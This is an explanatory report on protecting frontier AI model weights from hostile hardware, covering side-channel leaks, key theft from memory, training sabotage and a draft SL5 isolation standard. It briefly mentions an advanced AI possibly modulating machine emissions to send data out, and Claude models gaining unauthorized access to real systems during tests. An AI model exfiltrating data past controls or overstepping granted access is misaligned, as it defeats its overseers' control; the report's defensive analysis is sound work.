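Sound firmware and an isolated management network make it harder for an attacker to take control of a machine, but a machine leaks information just by running, and an attacker can collect it without having control. A hostile switch that carries only encrypted data can still record how much passes and when. Someone close to a chip can pick up faint electromagnetic signals or changes in its power use, and someone who can open the server can attach a device to its memory.

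Researchers have used these side channels to learn very different things:

| What leaked | Access the researchers had | Most advanced target |
|---|---|---|
| What users ask about | Encrypted traffic on the network | Commercial models, including frontier models of 2025 |
| A model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) | A sensor near the chip | Image models much smaller than frontier models |
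| A cryptographic key | An opened server or, for one older processor, software alone | Recent server processors from Intel and AMD |
| A working copy of all the weights | Perfect measurements in a simulation | An image model with 11 layers |

None of these studies copied the weights of a frontier model. Stealing a key is the most serious result for an AI developer, because the right key can unlock a complete copy of the weights.

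### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, each containing one or more tokens (words or parts of words). Encryption hides the content of each piece but leaves its length almost unchanged, so anyone monitoring the connection can see a series of sizes and times that depends on the answer.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this series reveals the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed in thousands of unrelated questions. They then trained software to identify the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could find up to a fifth of those conversations on 17 of the models with no false alarms. Google's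 Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sends many tokens at a time, leaked less than most.

The estimate extrapolates from laboratory tests on a single topic, and real traffic is messier. But the software improved with more data, and a government can collect far more than the researchers did.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

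One defense is padding, which adds random text of varying length to each piece of the response. The software's score combines how many target conversations it found with how many of its alarms were correct. Padding lowered that score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent on a model hosted by Microsoft. Another defense is batching, which sends several tokens together. Batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models tested, but for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Inserting fake packets helped that model about as much, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

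McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques, but said that better techniques could change this. *NetEcho* (2025), published a month earlier, suggests that such techniques already existed. It reports that prompts and answers were both reconstructed with an average success rate of 95 percent, and that existing defenses were ineffective in tests of seven mainstream services and setups.

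In these studies, the eavesdropper sits between the user and the service. An adversary who controls a switch inside the data center could also learn something about the developer's own work. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten small open models. From the size, timing and direction of the packets, their software identified the model 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It identified which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent 76.7 percent of the time.

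They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding and contract analysis. The software recognized the kind of task with up to 90.7 percent accuracy, and could still detect it from a single agent's traffic. A developer that uses agents to automate its research might reveal what it is working on. Real spying would be harder than this test, because the software had been trained on labeled examples of every task. The researchers also assumed that an observer could tell where one job ended and the next began, but many jobs overlap in a busy cluster.

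The links between accelerators leak in a similar way. In *NVBleed* (2025), a spy program running on the same machine as its target monitored activity on one NVLink connection and inferred which scientific application or deep learning model was running. The attack did not recover the weights.

Traffic patterns are a poor way to steal weights because the size of an encrypted weight file depends on how many numbers it contains and hardly at all on their values. An adversary who controls a switch might learn roughly how big a new model is and when the developer moves it. Sending uniform packets at a fixed rate would hide much of this, but training clusters have little bandwidth to spare, and McDonald and Bar Or note that this method uses a lot of extra bandwidth and adds delay.

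### Signals from the chip

A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes, and the changing current gives off electromagnetic signals. Researchers have used such signals since the 1990s to recover cryptographic keys from smart cards. More recently, they have tried this on neural networks by comparing many measurements with the signals expected for different weight values.

Architecture is easier to recover than weights. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used a cheap magnetic sensor to recover the full structure of several well-known image models from a GPU. A rival might find a secret architecture useful but would still have to train the model.

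In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe beside an exposed chip to recover weights from a two-layer network on a small NVIDIA computer meant for devices such as robots. They then detected faint signals related to the weights of a one-billion-weight language model running on a gaming GPU, from 100 centimeters away and through glass.

The test behind the second result gave the attacker a lot of help. The researchers assumed they already knew seven weights in a group, and still needed two million measurements to narrow down the eighth. They say exploiting the leak at a distance is "not yet practical." However, the signals clearly showed how many tokens the model had produced. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering users' prompts and the models' output from language models on edge devices, small computers outside data centers.

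Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief does not always need every weight. Some companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and only that set is secret. This does not help a thief who targets a frontier developer that has never released its base model.

The strongest evidence against copying a whole model this way comes from Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. They simulated an attacker who could measure a chip perfectly, with no noise, and asked how many measurements it would take to get a copy as accurate as the original:

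| Target | Layers | Noise-free measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard encryption method (exact key) | Counted as 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image model | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, a larger image model | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, an image model introduced in 2015 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number grew exponentially with the number of layers. One reason is that each layer discards some information, so the data reaching later layers varies less and gives the attacker less to compare. Another is that chips round when they add a long series of numbers, so slightly different weights can produce exactly the same total, and the attacker cannot tell which one is right.

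Realistic noise made the task much harder. Qaiss and colleagues used an earlier experiment on a real GPU to estimate the noise, then simulated over 12 million measurements of another image model. They recovered 34 percent of the first layer's weights exactly, and under 2 percent of the second layer's. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. The researchers concluded that their techniques are "unlikely to scale to such large modern models."

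Someone may still find a better technique, and even a partial copy has some value. When the researchers kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, they needed much less training data to match the original. They also left open whether models that compute with whole numbers would be easier to copy. For now, a state that wanted a frontier model would have little reason to extract it from the chips weight by weight.

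### Keys stolen from memory

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts protected data before writing it to the server's main memory. In fall 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat this protection using a device placed between the processor and its memory.

The attacks are cheap. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers spent under $1,000 on hardware and needed less than 45 minutes to steal a signing key from an Intel processor. They used the key to forge an attestation and join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, where they obtained a secret that the network shares only with trusted machines.

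According to Intel's announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the WireTap work to newer memory and Intel's later server processors. It also works against AMD's equivalent protection.

TEE.fail also affects accelerators, because NVIDIA's protection depends on the host processor's, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack therefore "also breaks GPU attestation." An operator with sound accelerators could still be unable to trust their attestations because of a weakness in the host processor.

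*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repetitions. Fixing this requires changing the processor hardware, because a software update cannot remove the weakness. The TEE.fail researchers recommended software countermeasures in the meantime, but The Hacker News reported that these are likely to be expensive. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

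The chipmakers did not promise a fix. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans to provide one because physical attacks are "out of scope" for its product. Intel said the new research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

This position is reasonable for many cloud customers because their provider guards the building, and *TEE Anchor* also describes guarded data centers as harder to attack. It is much less reassuring for a mixed-vendor data center, because the companies that build, ship and repair a server all have physical access to it, some of them before it reaches the data center. An operator should not rely on confidential computing for protection against a hostile server supplier.

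Guards also cannot stop an attack that needs only software. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how researchers extracted a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, without opening the machine. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, and the paper calls protecting such secrets "the absolute cornerstone of confidential computing."

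### Why a key matters more than a few weights

Side channels usually leak slowly, so a key of a few dozen bytes is a much better target than a whole model. The attacker must recover the key exactly, but this can be much easier than recovering a model. In a simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, fewer than ten perfect measurements revealed an encryption key, while 200,000 were not enough for an old image model.

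A thief can also use a stolen attestation key to get the weights' decryption key, if the developer releases that key to any machine that passes attestation. The decryption key unlocks the exact weights, so the thief doesn't have to guess at them layer by layer. Stealing the decryption key directly would be even more useful.

The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the system that hands out decryption keys. A developer can make this harder by accepting only machines it has registered itself. WireTap similarly advises blockchain networks not to let just anyone join as a trusted machine. But registration does not help if the stolen key came from one of the developer's own servers, so the developer also has to protect those servers physically.

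### Shielding, distance and tamper detection

Metal shielding would stop the leak that Horvath and colleagues measured from 100 centimeters away. The draft SL5 standard requires shielded racks for machines in a weight enclave, the isolated zone for systems that need direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues use an NSA specification that requires the rack to weaken signals from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power.

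The room around the racks also needs shielding, along with power conditioning to stop anyone from reading signals off the electrical supply. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) notes that the usual construction rules for secure government rooms do not achieve 100 decibels of attenuation. Reaching that level takes a shield on all six sides, special doors, filters, and treatment of every opening. AI racks need openings for power, fiber and coolant, so shielding thousands of accelerators would be a large engineering job.

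The draft does not settle whether racks need the full 100 decibels or whether a weaker specification would be enough. The published experiments on weights do not seem to justify 100 decibels. But keys are easier to recover than weights, and the draft assumes an attacker years ahead of public research. It also raises the possibility that an advanced AI model could vary its machine's emissions to send messages out.

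Distance is a cheaper protection. Horvath and colleagues got better results with half as many measurements from 25 centimeters away with nothing in between than from 100 centimeters away through glass. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by keeping visitors and other companies' equipment well away from the racks. Neither distance nor shielding keeps signals from an adversary-supplied component already inside the rack, although the data it collected would still have to leave the building.

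To counter attacks on memory, the draft SL5 standard requires accelerators in a weight enclave to detect physical tampering, and suggests that they might respond by erasing sensitive data. This protection must extend beyond the root of trust to the computing cores and memory, because they hold unencrypted weights while the chip is running. The draft also requires each accelerator to have a separate key store that the host cannot read.

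Personnel rules can help sooner than new chips. The draft requires at least two authorized people in the secure area at all times and a constant escort for vendors' technicians. These rules would make it hard for anyone to spend 45 minutes alone with an open server. They would not catch a device attached before delivery, so operators would still need to inspect servers on arrival. The tamper-resistant accelerators may take years, because chipmakers have to design such features in from the start, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable ones will be available in time.

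## Could hostile equipment spoil a training run?

Escorts and tamper detection keep strangers away from the servers, but they do little about an authorized component that fails or makes small errors. A hostile supplier could cause either problem deliberately. Both also happen often by accident, and developers have published a good deal about those accidents.

### Why one bad part can hold up thousands

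Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, groups of accelerators called replicas process different batches of training data with identical copies of the model. Each replica computes gradients, which are used to correct the weights. The replicas then combine their gradients over the fabric, and every copy applies the same total before the next step begins.

No accelerator can move on until the exchange is complete, so the slowest one delays all the others. While training Llama 3, Meta found that one slow GPU could slow thousands of others and often looked like a slow network, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *TrainMover* (2024) cites a study in which actual network problems slowed 40 to 50 percent of large training jobs, by 15 to 35 percent on average.

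If a part fails completely, the traditional design stops the whole job, replaces the machine and restarts everything from the last checkpoint. If recovery takes $r$ minutes and a failure comes every $m$ minutes, the share of time left for useful training is roughly

$$1 - \frac{r}{m}$$

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta training run on that many GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover, so only 44 percent of its time would be productive. At that scale, even a modest rise in failures would waste a lot of computing time, whatever the cause.

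### How often runs fail by accident

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days it counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. The 419 unplanned interruptions averaged about one every three hours. GPU problems accounted for 58.7 percent of the unplanned interruptions, switches and cables for 8.4 percent, and network cards for 1.7 percent. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, and software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work.

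Salpekar and colleagues published newer figures for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The categories differ a little, so the comparison is rough:

| | Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected interruptions counted | 419 | 678 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Silent data corruption | 1.4% | 5.5%, including other numerical errors |
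| Time spent on useful training | Over 90% | 95–97% |

Network parts cause a modest share of training problems at Meta, but the share varies between clusters. In *L4* (2025), a study of 428 training failures, network faults were the most common kind of hardware fault.

Some of Meta's newer failures came from a firmware bug that left its flash drives unable to write data. The bug was an accident, but it is a warning for mixed-vendor data centers, because one supplier's firmware can disable many otherwise working machines.

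Google's own chips fail often too. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run spread over several 8,960-chip groups in multiple data centers, where hardware problems interrupted the run several times an hour.

### Hardware that computes the wrong answer

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a dead switch because the chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. It is usually caused by a manufacturing defect or wear. Meta (2025) put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators might contain a hundred faulty ones.

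For *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. They found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, a rate of about one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Most incidents set off no alarm in the training software. When they ran the same small program 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong.

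A bad gradient spreads because it goes into the shared total, which every copy of the model then applies. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers had to work backward from those weights to find the faulty server. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to multiple days.

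Sometimes the damage is obvious because the loss, a running measure of the model's errors, shoots up or becomes an invalid number. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can look much the same as in a sound run while the weights drift away from their correct values. A normal loss curve therefore does not prove that the hardware computed correctly. The drifted model isn't necessarily worse, since two sound runs can also end with different weights. However, Meta warns that subtly corrupted gradients can go unnoticed for weeks or months, while the run appears to progress without actually improving.

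### Would anyone recognize sabotage?

Engineers already have trouble telling a hardware fault from a software bug, because both can produce the same error message. For one month of large jobs at the company, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes 21 frozen jobs to infrastructure and five to the engineers' own code. It attributes another common error, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, to infrastructure 21 times and to code 41 times.

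Repeating the run may not reveal whether hardware is at fault either. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance job that engineers ran ten times from the same checkpoint. Faulty hardware made the loss spike in six of the runs, at different steps. In other cases, engineers spent weeks looking for software bugs that did not exist.

Standard hardware tests miss many defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent of them, while Lei and colleagues report that diagnostic tools caught about 70 percent. Both studies come from ByteDance, so the gap probably reflects different tests. Only a quarter of the faults in Zheng's study appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40 percent appeared around a year later, so even a thorough acceptance test on delivery would have missed most of them.

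An engineer who finds a server giving wrong answers has little reason to suspect sabotage, because a worn chip can cause the same symptoms and is much more likely. Reliability teams also put restarting the job ahead of finding the cause. When ByteDance's system cannot identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole group of suspect machines and resumes the job. This is a sensible way to keep thousands of GPUs busy, but it may leave the cause unknown.

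A developer worried about sabotage would have to keep the removed parts and investigate some of them later. Comparing failures by supplier and firmware version, as well as by machine, would also help. Every silent fault that Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same device, as one would expect from damaged hardware. Errors that appeared on many healthy machines after one supplier's update would be harder to explain that way, but they could come from an innocent firmware bug as well as from sabotage.

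The lists of failures from Meta and ByteDance include no case of sabotage. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the lists sort failures by part or symptom, not motive, and companies choose what to publish. In one public case of sabotage, ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training, and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. By the company's account, the target was not a frontier model and no hostile component was involved.

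### What one changed bit can do

A harmful change can be very small, as an experiment on GPU memory shows. Memory chips store each weight as a string of bits, and rapid, repeated access to one part of a chip can disturb neighboring parts and flip a bit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports such flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. A single flipped bit cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71 percent to about 0.1 percent. Other flips barely changed the results, so the damage depends heavily on which bit changes.

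The attack worked only when the attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the victim and error-correcting code (ECC) was switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory find and repair small errors. The researchers saw no bit flips on the A100, a data center GPU with a different type of memory. They attacked finished models in use, not models in training.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on system-level ECC, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Lin and colleagues found that this would stop their attack but slow AI tasks on the A6000 by 3 to 10 percent. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that nobody was known to be exploiting the weakness at the time.

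In August 2026, researchers at the same university defeated ECC on four workstation cards, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as complete protection on its own. A notice from OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, relays NVIDIA's advice to also isolate the host's memory and to use data center products where security matters more.

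For an AI developer, these experiments are better evidence about the effects of a changed weight than about the threat from hostile suppliers. A switch or power shelf does not run programs on a GPU, and the draft SL5 standard would allow only approved, signed code on the accelerators in a weight enclave.

A training run may also be easier to rescue than a finished model that nobody is checking. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied hardware errors during the training of language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. When their detector flagged a suspicious update, repeating the latest training step limited the harm effectively. However, the method depends on noticing the error promptly, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger than those tested.

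### Which defenses work against deliberate change?

Most tools that protect training runs were designed to handle accidental faults, and some are much less effective against an attacker who knows about them.

| Defense | Against accidents | Against deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs most small memory errors | Makes tampering harder, but researchers have defeated it on some cards |
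| Ordinary checksums on links | Detect damaged data | Little help, because whoever changes the data can also recompute the checksum |
| Authenticated links | Detect damaged data | Detect changes made between the endpoints, but not by an endpoint |
| Repeated computation | Detects many wrong results | Helps if the second machine is not compromised in the same way |
| Signed checkpoints | Detect damaged files | Detect changes made after signing |
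| Spare machines and paths | Keep the job going | Help if the spares do not share the weakness |

The sender on an authenticated link computes each check with a secret key, which an ordinary checksum doesn't use. A hostile switch between two accelerators doesn't have the key, so it cannot alter a gradient and produce a matching check.

ECC protects numbers stored in memory, but Zheng and colleagues found that the faults in their GPUs arose during calculation, where ECC could not detect them.

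Repeating the calculation covers that gap. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results, which was about 0.25 percent of steps. Of those repeats, 6 percent revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. Meta describes repeating randomly chosen steps on separate "shadow" machines. Random checks are better for detecting deliberate changes because they don't depend on a suspicious result, but they require more machines and data movement.

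These comparisons work only if healthy machines produce exactly the same answer each time. Zheng and colleagues report that making training repeatable did not measurably slow it at ByteDance, and Lei and colleagues' monitoring system slowed jobs by only 0.86 percent. Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave such checks out. The harder problem is that two chips with the same hidden function could produce the same wrong answer and pass the comparison. Comparing chips from different makers would help in principle, but such chips often round numbers differently, so their answers may not match exactly even when both are sound.

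Signing a checkpoint lets the developer detect any later change to the file, which matters because another company may have supplied the storage. The signature doesn't show that the weights were right when the developer signed them. By the estimates in Zheng's study, a GPU that fails only rarely could spoil ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices, so a developer also needs to keep older checkpoints. ByteDance already spreads backup copies so that no single group of failing machines can destroy them all. This would also protect against a hostile supplier if the developer divided the copies between different makers' storage.

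Fast recovery is the main way to protect availability. After a local failure, Google's system continues with fewer chips and loses tens of seconds, down from ten minutes or more. The design from Salpekar and colleagues restarts only the failed replica while the others keep training. In their tests, it cut the delay to three minutes and raised productive time to 80 percent.

Both systems work best when only a few parts fail at once, as in most accidents. But a supplier whose firmware runs in every switch could stop them all together, and a spare switch of the same model would not help. Thiergart and colleagues call for diverse suppliers where feasible.

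Using more suppliers increases the risk of tampering, though, because each one is another company whose parts handle the data. Meta's layout could partly address this problem. It keeps each replica within one building or zone, so a developer could confine distrusted switches to a single replica and lose only that replica's work if the switches stopped working. That replica's gradients would still be added to the shared total, so the developer would need authenticated links inside the replica to keep the switches from altering the model.

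## Which separation measures protect the weights if a component is hostile?

Authenticated links work even when the switch between two accelerators is hostile, because the accelerators check the data themselves. This suggests testing any measure that separates weights from distrusted equipment by asking whether it would still work if the component it relies on were hostile.

Every separation measure relies on some component, so none protects the weights against every hostile component. An operator can identify which parts have to come from a trusted supplier by checking which components each measure relies on.

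| Measure | What it relies on | If that is hostile | What it still protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual network segmentation | The switches | The switch can pass data between segments | Compromised servers in another segment |
| Separate physical networks | Every device on the weights' own network | The device can read whatever reaches it unencrypted | Everything on the other network |
| Separate management plane | Management switches, login servers and workstations | An attacker may reach the BMCs | Hostile equipment on the data network |
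| Encryption between accelerators | The accelerators | They can leak what they decrypt | Switches, transceivers and cables |
| Confidential computing | The accelerator, and often the host processor | It can read the weights | Storage, the network and the host's software |
| Air gap | The people and devices that carry data across it | They can carry weights out | Remote attackers, and most ways of sending data out |
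| Limit on outbound data | The device that enforces the limit | The limit disappears | Theft by almost any other device inside |

### Separation by software and by cable

Virtual segmentation depends on shared switches to keep each group's traffic apart. Whoever controls a switch's firmware can make it ignore the divisions while the administrators' settings still show separate networks. Segmentation therefore can't be relied on to protect the weights if an untrusted switch enforces it.

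Network segmentation is still useful against an intruder who has taken over a server but not the switch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave this as the purpose of segmentation when it listed ten controls for its weights in February 2026.

Separation that depends on settings can also fail without hostile hardware. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The company was running the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in a third party's test environment gave them internet access.

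Separate switches and cables give much stronger protection. If no cable joins two clusters, a hostile switch in one has no network path to the other, whatever its firmware does. This doesn't help if the hostile switch is in the cluster that holds the weights, so the operator has to be able to identify trusted equipment and keep everything else out of that cluster. That is feasible for switches but much harder for optical transceivers, since most of them come from Chinese firms.

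The operator also pays for a second set of switches and can't use one cluster's idle machines for the other's work. The two clusters may still share power, cooling and fire suppression. Thiergart and colleagues list how to isolate such shared systems between secure areas as an unsolved question.

A separate management network keeps a hostile data switch away from the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs), but a hostile management switch would be on the path to all of them. Encrypting administrators' sessions would stop that switch from reading passwords, but the switch could still send its own traffic to a BMC with a known flaw. Because a cluster needs relatively few management switches, buying them from a trusted supplier is one of the cheaper precautions.

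### Encryption between trusted endpoints

With encryption, the operator has to trust the devices at each end of a link but not the switch between them. Before two accelerators exchange data, each proves its identity with a key held in its hardware. They then agree on a temporary key that the switch never learns.

Encryption between trusted endpoints keeps the weights confidential even if a hostile switch copies every packet. It also lets the endpoints detect alterations, but the switch can still block traffic and observe packet sizes and timing.

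The draft SL5 standard requires this protection on all links between the chips in a weight enclave, including the short NVLink connections inside a rack. It also requires the accelerators to authenticate each other without help from the host processors, so that a compromised host cannot introduce a fake accelerator.

Thiergart and colleagues treat the route through the host as a separate problem that needs its own encryption. Data should be encrypted at its source, and only the accelerator should be able to decrypt it. The accelerator must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything and restore it only after encrypting the results, because otherwise the host could read the data while it is unencrypted.

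If the network card, rather than the accelerator, encrypts the traffic, it has to be as trustworthy as the accelerator, because data passes between the two unencrypted. Encryption also slows training on some fabrics, whose switches can add up gradients in transit to reduce the data that accelerators exchange. Switches cannot do this with data they cannot read, so an operator who distrusts them has to give up the feature.

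### What confidential computing adds

Encrypted links protect weights only in transit. Confidential computing also protects them on the machine that uses them, which matters most to a developer that rents its machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights "without too much difficulty," though at great risk to the companies' business and reputation. This is an inference about ordinary data center practice, and the post reports no such theft. Still, a cloud company chooses the hardware, employs the technicians and runs the management network, so a developer without confidential computing depends heavily on that company's good behavior.

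The Decoder reported that OpenAI proposed that the industry build systems to keep weights encrypted until they are loaded onto a GPU and allow only authorized GPUs to decrypt them. OpenAI was not describing a system it had already installed.

Confidential computing protects the weights if storage, switches or host software are hostile, but not if the accelerator is, because the accelerator holds the decrypted weights. Whether it protects them from a hostile host processor depends on the product. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that even a fully compromised host could not access it. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators do not meet this standard because they still depend on the host processor to control access. Cheap physical attacks also remain a weakness.

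Thiergart and colleagues identify another gap. A host that cannot read the weights still controls which operations the accelerator runs. Each operation may be harmless and properly approved, but a hostile host might combine several to release protected data. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent these "composition attacks."

The draft suggests two possible remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which excludes the host processor from its trusted components and has the accelerator's firmware check that tasks run in an approved order. The second is to merge many small operations into a few larger programs and allow only those checked for leaks. A developer could do this without waiting for chipmakers, but it would make its engineers' work harder. The draft leaves open whether either approach suits everyday work such as training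 and fine-tuning.

### How the SL5 draft combines the measures

The draft addresses these gaps by putting several measures around the weights, so that the failure of one does not expose them. It is a preliminary version, 0.1, from a nonprofit group called the SL5 Task Force, which expects to revise it significantly. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare. The group wants leading AI developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but notes that this does not mean they endorse the contents.

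The design has several layers:

| Zone | What is inside | What may cross its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Data that has just arrived from outside | Data that passes screening may go in |
| SL5 network | Researchers' workstations, experiments and less sensitive models | No connection to outside networks; encrypted links to other SL5 sites |
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning, the running of protected models, and research on their inner workings | Tested and signed code may go in; results may come out at a limited rate |
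| Accelerator | Readable weights, while it computes | Encrypted data only |

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network, and wireless devices are banned from its rooms. The enclaves inside it are more restricted, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run in a confined environment elsewhere on the SL5 network, away from the weights.

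A hostile switch inside a weight enclave cannot read the data it forwards if the accelerators encrypt their links. If that encryption fails, the switch can read the data but has no outside connection to send it over. If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the rate limit on outbound data still slows the theft. Encryption does not stop a hostile accelerator, because it holds the keys, but the air gap and the rate limit still confine it. The main strength of this design for a mixed-vendor data center is that the outer measures do not depend on the components inside being trustworthy.

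Separation measures do much less to protect integrity and availability than confidentiality. A component may already be compromised when it arrives at an air-gapped site, and it needs no outside connection to corrupt a calculation or stop working on a set date. Training data also has to come in from outside. Thiergart and colleagues want automated tools to screen all of it in the staging area and people to review what the tools flag, but they concede that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

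The air gap also prevents a developer from using an SL5 network to serve ordinary customers, because the public cannot reach anything on it. A company that sells access to its best model would have to keep copies at connected sites, where the air gap does not protect them.

The draft responds that such models will increasingly be most valuable inside the company, for automated AI research. A developer could then keep its newest model in the enclave and sell an older one. This plan is reasonable before a model's release, which may be when a rival state wants it most. It becomes harder to follow when a competitor releases a better model and the developer needs the revenue from selling its newest one.

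### How slow does the exit have to be?

Limits on outbound data exploit the size of the weights. If a model takes up $S$ bytes and the attacker needs at least $T$ seconds to copy it out, the connection can carry no more than

$$r = \frac{8S}{T}$$

bits per second.

A US export rule contains a number for $T$. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, sets conditions for data center operators that want standing permission to receive advanced American chips abroad. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule that introduced the supplement, but the text was still in the regulations in August 2026.

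Paragraph 15 requires the operator to keep the weights of the advanced models that the rule controls on devices that no other organization uses. The operator must also work out how fast each interface to the weights needs to send data for its legitimate purpose, then monitor the interface and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights through the interface in six months or less at the capped rate, the interface is still legal, but it may offer only a narrow, well-defined set of functions, such as answering prompts, and the operator must review and secure it against extraction.

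Transferring a one-terabyte model over six months means an average speed of about 0.5 megabits per second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. One of the 400-gigabit links that AI clusters use by the thousand could transfer the same model in 20 seconds.

A limit of 0.5 megabits per second is workable only if the useful output is small. Thiergart and colleagues state this condition themselves: the protected models must be much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave, and if they are not, the developer needs other controls. Text is compact, but a popular service produces a lot of it. The figures below assume that a model writes 50 tokens per second for each answer and that a token takes up four bytes:

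| Answers in progress at once | Outbound data needed | Time to copy one terabyte at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.48 megabits per second | About six months |
| 10,000 | 16 megabits per second | Just under six days |
| 1 million | 1.6 gigabits per second | About 83 minutes |

A research team could work within the tightest of these limits, but a large public service would have to rely instead on narrow interfaces and on detecting unusual traffic. Automated research falls between the two, because thousands of AI agents working at once could produce as much text as a medium-sized product.

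Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out of the enclave. The developer can send only the model's answer, without its written reasoning, or combine many results into one. Systems that need a lot of the model's output can move inside the enclave. The protected model could also write only the high-level plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside to carry it out. All of these save bandwidth by restricting how researchers use the model, in ways they will probably notice.

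Larger models are easier to protect this way. The limit for a ten-terabyte model could allow ten times as much outbound data over the same six months. Anthropic has described its weights as "multi-terabyte," so the one-terabyte example is on the strict side for a frontier model.

The SL5 draft assumes an attacker that can spend years on one operation, so a limit at the export rule's threshold, where theft would take six months, would delay the attacker but not stop it. The delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to notice the theft, and because a frontier model may be out of date by the time the copy is complete. The draft says the limit should make theft infeasible within an acceptable time, but leaves the threshold for later versions.

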